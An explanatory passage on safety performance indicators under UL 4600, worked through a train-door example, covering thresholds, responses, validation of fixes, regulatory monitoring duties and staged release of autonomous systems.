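For assumptions that take longer to check, UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has to treat the claim as false. However, a claim can also be false when the measurement has not crossed the threshold.

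Under UL 4600, companies cannot rely only on lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators give warning before anyone is hurt. For example, a robot that keeps changing its plan or triggering its own safety limits may be losing its safety margin, even if no single event counts as a failure.

Leveson and Thomas recommend deriving leading indicators from the assumptions in the hazard analysis, because a company may otherwise use whatever data it already collects. They also suggest actions that help keep an assumption true, preparations in case it fails, and "signposts", which are planned changes that should prompt engineers to recheck the assumption. A new railway timetable could be a signpost.

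The commuter train's faster doors, which are safe only if the guard checks the platform first, show how such an indicator could work. Suppose the safety case claims that a door traps and drags a passenger at most once in 10 million departures. The engineers assume that guards skip the check at most once in 1,000 departures, and that one skipped check in 10,000 leads to an accident:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

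*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what engineers should specify for each condition they monitor. For the doors, they could write:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The assumption | Guards skip the check on at most one departure in 1,000 |
| The signal, and how often to update it | A camera records whether the guard faces the platform before closing the doors. The railway counts skipped checks every week, over 20,000 departures |
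| The threshold | 30 skipped checks in a week |
| The response and its deadline | The railway makes the doors close more slowly within two days, then looks for the cause |
| The person responsible | The head of safety, who does not need the timetable planners' agreement |

If guards skip one check in 1,000, the railway will count an average of 20 skipped checks a week. If the skipped checks are independent, the count will reach 30 by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If guards skip twice as many, it will reach 30 in about 96% of weeks. Real counts would vary more, because guards skip more checks on days when many trains run late.

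Counting accidents would take far longer. The railway has about a million departures a year, so it would average one accident every ten years at the claimed rate and one every five years at double that rate. The chance of three years without an accident is 74% at the claimed rate and 55% at the doubled rate. Three accident-free years would therefore be very weak evidence of whether guards had changed their habits.

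The camera has weaknesses too. A guard can face the platform while reading a message, and the camera provides no evidence about the assumption that only one skipped check in 10,000 leads to an accident. Ratiu and colleagues propose second-level indicators to find such gaps, though they describe their proposal as initial work. If a door drags a passenger in a month when every indicator was below its threshold, the railway knows that its set of indicators is incomplete.

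Companies also have considerable freedom in setting thresholds. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that under UL 4600, "safe" means the remaining risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case, which the company writes. If the railway had set the threshold at 60 skipped checks, it would have had fewer alarms, but the train would have been less safe.

### Choosing a response

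Suppose the count reaches 45 and stays there. The railway has four main options, each of which relies on a new assumption.

| Response | Example | Advantage | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the permitted use | Run the new trains only outside the rush hour | It takes effect within a day | Trains outside the rush hour rarely run late |
| Change the system | Fit a sensor that stops the doors when something is in the way | It works even if the guard does not look | The sensor can detect a thin strap |
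| Change the surroundings or training | Allow longer stops in the timetable, or retrain the guards | The trains stay as they are | Guards use the extra time, or the training, to check properly |
| Withdraw the system | Bring back the old trains | It removes the new doors' hazard completely | The old trains are safe enough and still available |

Retraining is probably the least effective of these if the guards already know the rule and skip the check because they are late. Longer stops would remove that reason.

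The railway could also combine responses, for example by restricting the trains at once and fitting sensors later. Ratiu and colleagues note that the time available depends on the size of the fleet and on how much the risk has increased. A fault that would cause one injury a year in 100 cars would cause about two a week in 10,000, so a repair that takes three months might be acceptable for the small fleet but not the large one.

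### Why a fix needs validation too

If the railway fits the sensor, verification can show that the doors stop for a standard test block and that the new software has not changed anything else, but not what guards will do once they trust the sensor. They might skip the check on one departure in ten, instead of about one in 440 (45 a week). Skipped checks would then be about 44 times as common, and the sensor would have to prevent nearly 98% of the resulting accidents to keep the risk where it was.

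Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company updated their software, although some of those incidents may have had other causes. A company therefore has to keep measuring after a fix. Under UL 4600, it also has to review its indicators when it updates the software and record which version each measurement came from. Otherwise, a good record with the old version could hide a problem with the new one. For learned components, Ullrich and colleagues consider earlier proofs and validations obsolete after any further training.

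Even if safety improves after the fix, the fix may not be the cause. If the railway acts after an unusually bad week, the next week will probably be better whatever the railway does. To test whether sensors help, it could fit them to half of its trains first and compare how often the doors catch passengers on each half.

### Who has to watch and act?

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes. The binding duties come from product and vehicle law.

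In the United States, a NHTSA order issued in 2021 and amended in 2025 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, the most serious within five days. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must also notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. The crash reports cover problems only after they cause a crash, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone may not appear in them. The recall duty applies to such a car only once the company or NHTSA has decided that it has a defect.

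The EU's AI Act will require more active monitoring. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten if someone may have died as a result. Organisations that use the systems will also have to monitor them and tell the provider about risks.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. Cars mostly come under separate approval rules.

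UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires the manufacturer to monitor safety-relevant incidents once the cars are on the road and report critical ones to the authority that approved the cars. It has been in force since 2021 in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. A broader UN regulation, which its drafters scheduled for a vote in June 2026, would extend such duties to automated driving systems in general.

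### Learning at the public's expense

Relying on monitoring after release exposes some people to assumptions that may be wrong. Leahy and colleagues object that collecting enough real-world data to measure a rare accident rate would mean using unverified systems for a long time. The people exposed include pedestrians crossing in front of a driverless taxi, who, unlike its passengers, have not chosen to use it.

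Ullrich and colleagues reply that assumptions cannot be validated without real use, although they want developers to start in simulation and move to the real world gradually. Their argument is strongest for habits that take time to form. Nobody can observe how guards treat a door after three years until they have used it for three years. The argument does not justify skipping tests that a company could have done itself. The Patriot's designers, for example, could have tested what happened to its clock after 100 hours before it was used in a war. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a company to list the assumptions it still has to test on the public and explain why it cannot test them anywhere else.

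Staged release reduces the harm from a false assumption. For example, a false assumption might cause a serious accident in one trip in 100,000, but a harmless warning sign, such as sudden braking, in one trip in 500.

| Trips in the first week | Serious accidents expected | Warning signs expected |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 2,000 |

If the service makes 5,000 trips in its first week, there is a 95% chance that nobody has a serious accident, but the company will still see about ten warning signs. If it counts only accidents, it will probably see none and expand the service. Staged release therefore depends on tracking leading indicators, such as these warning signs, and on setting a rule in advance for when to stop.

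The stages also have to last long enough for habits to form. A company that doubles its fleet every month could reach full size before its first customers have become careless. It can partly address this by continuing to study those customers after the wider release. If a manufacturer sells 500 heaters one year before the rest, it can visit those homes in their third winter, while most of its other customers are still in their second.
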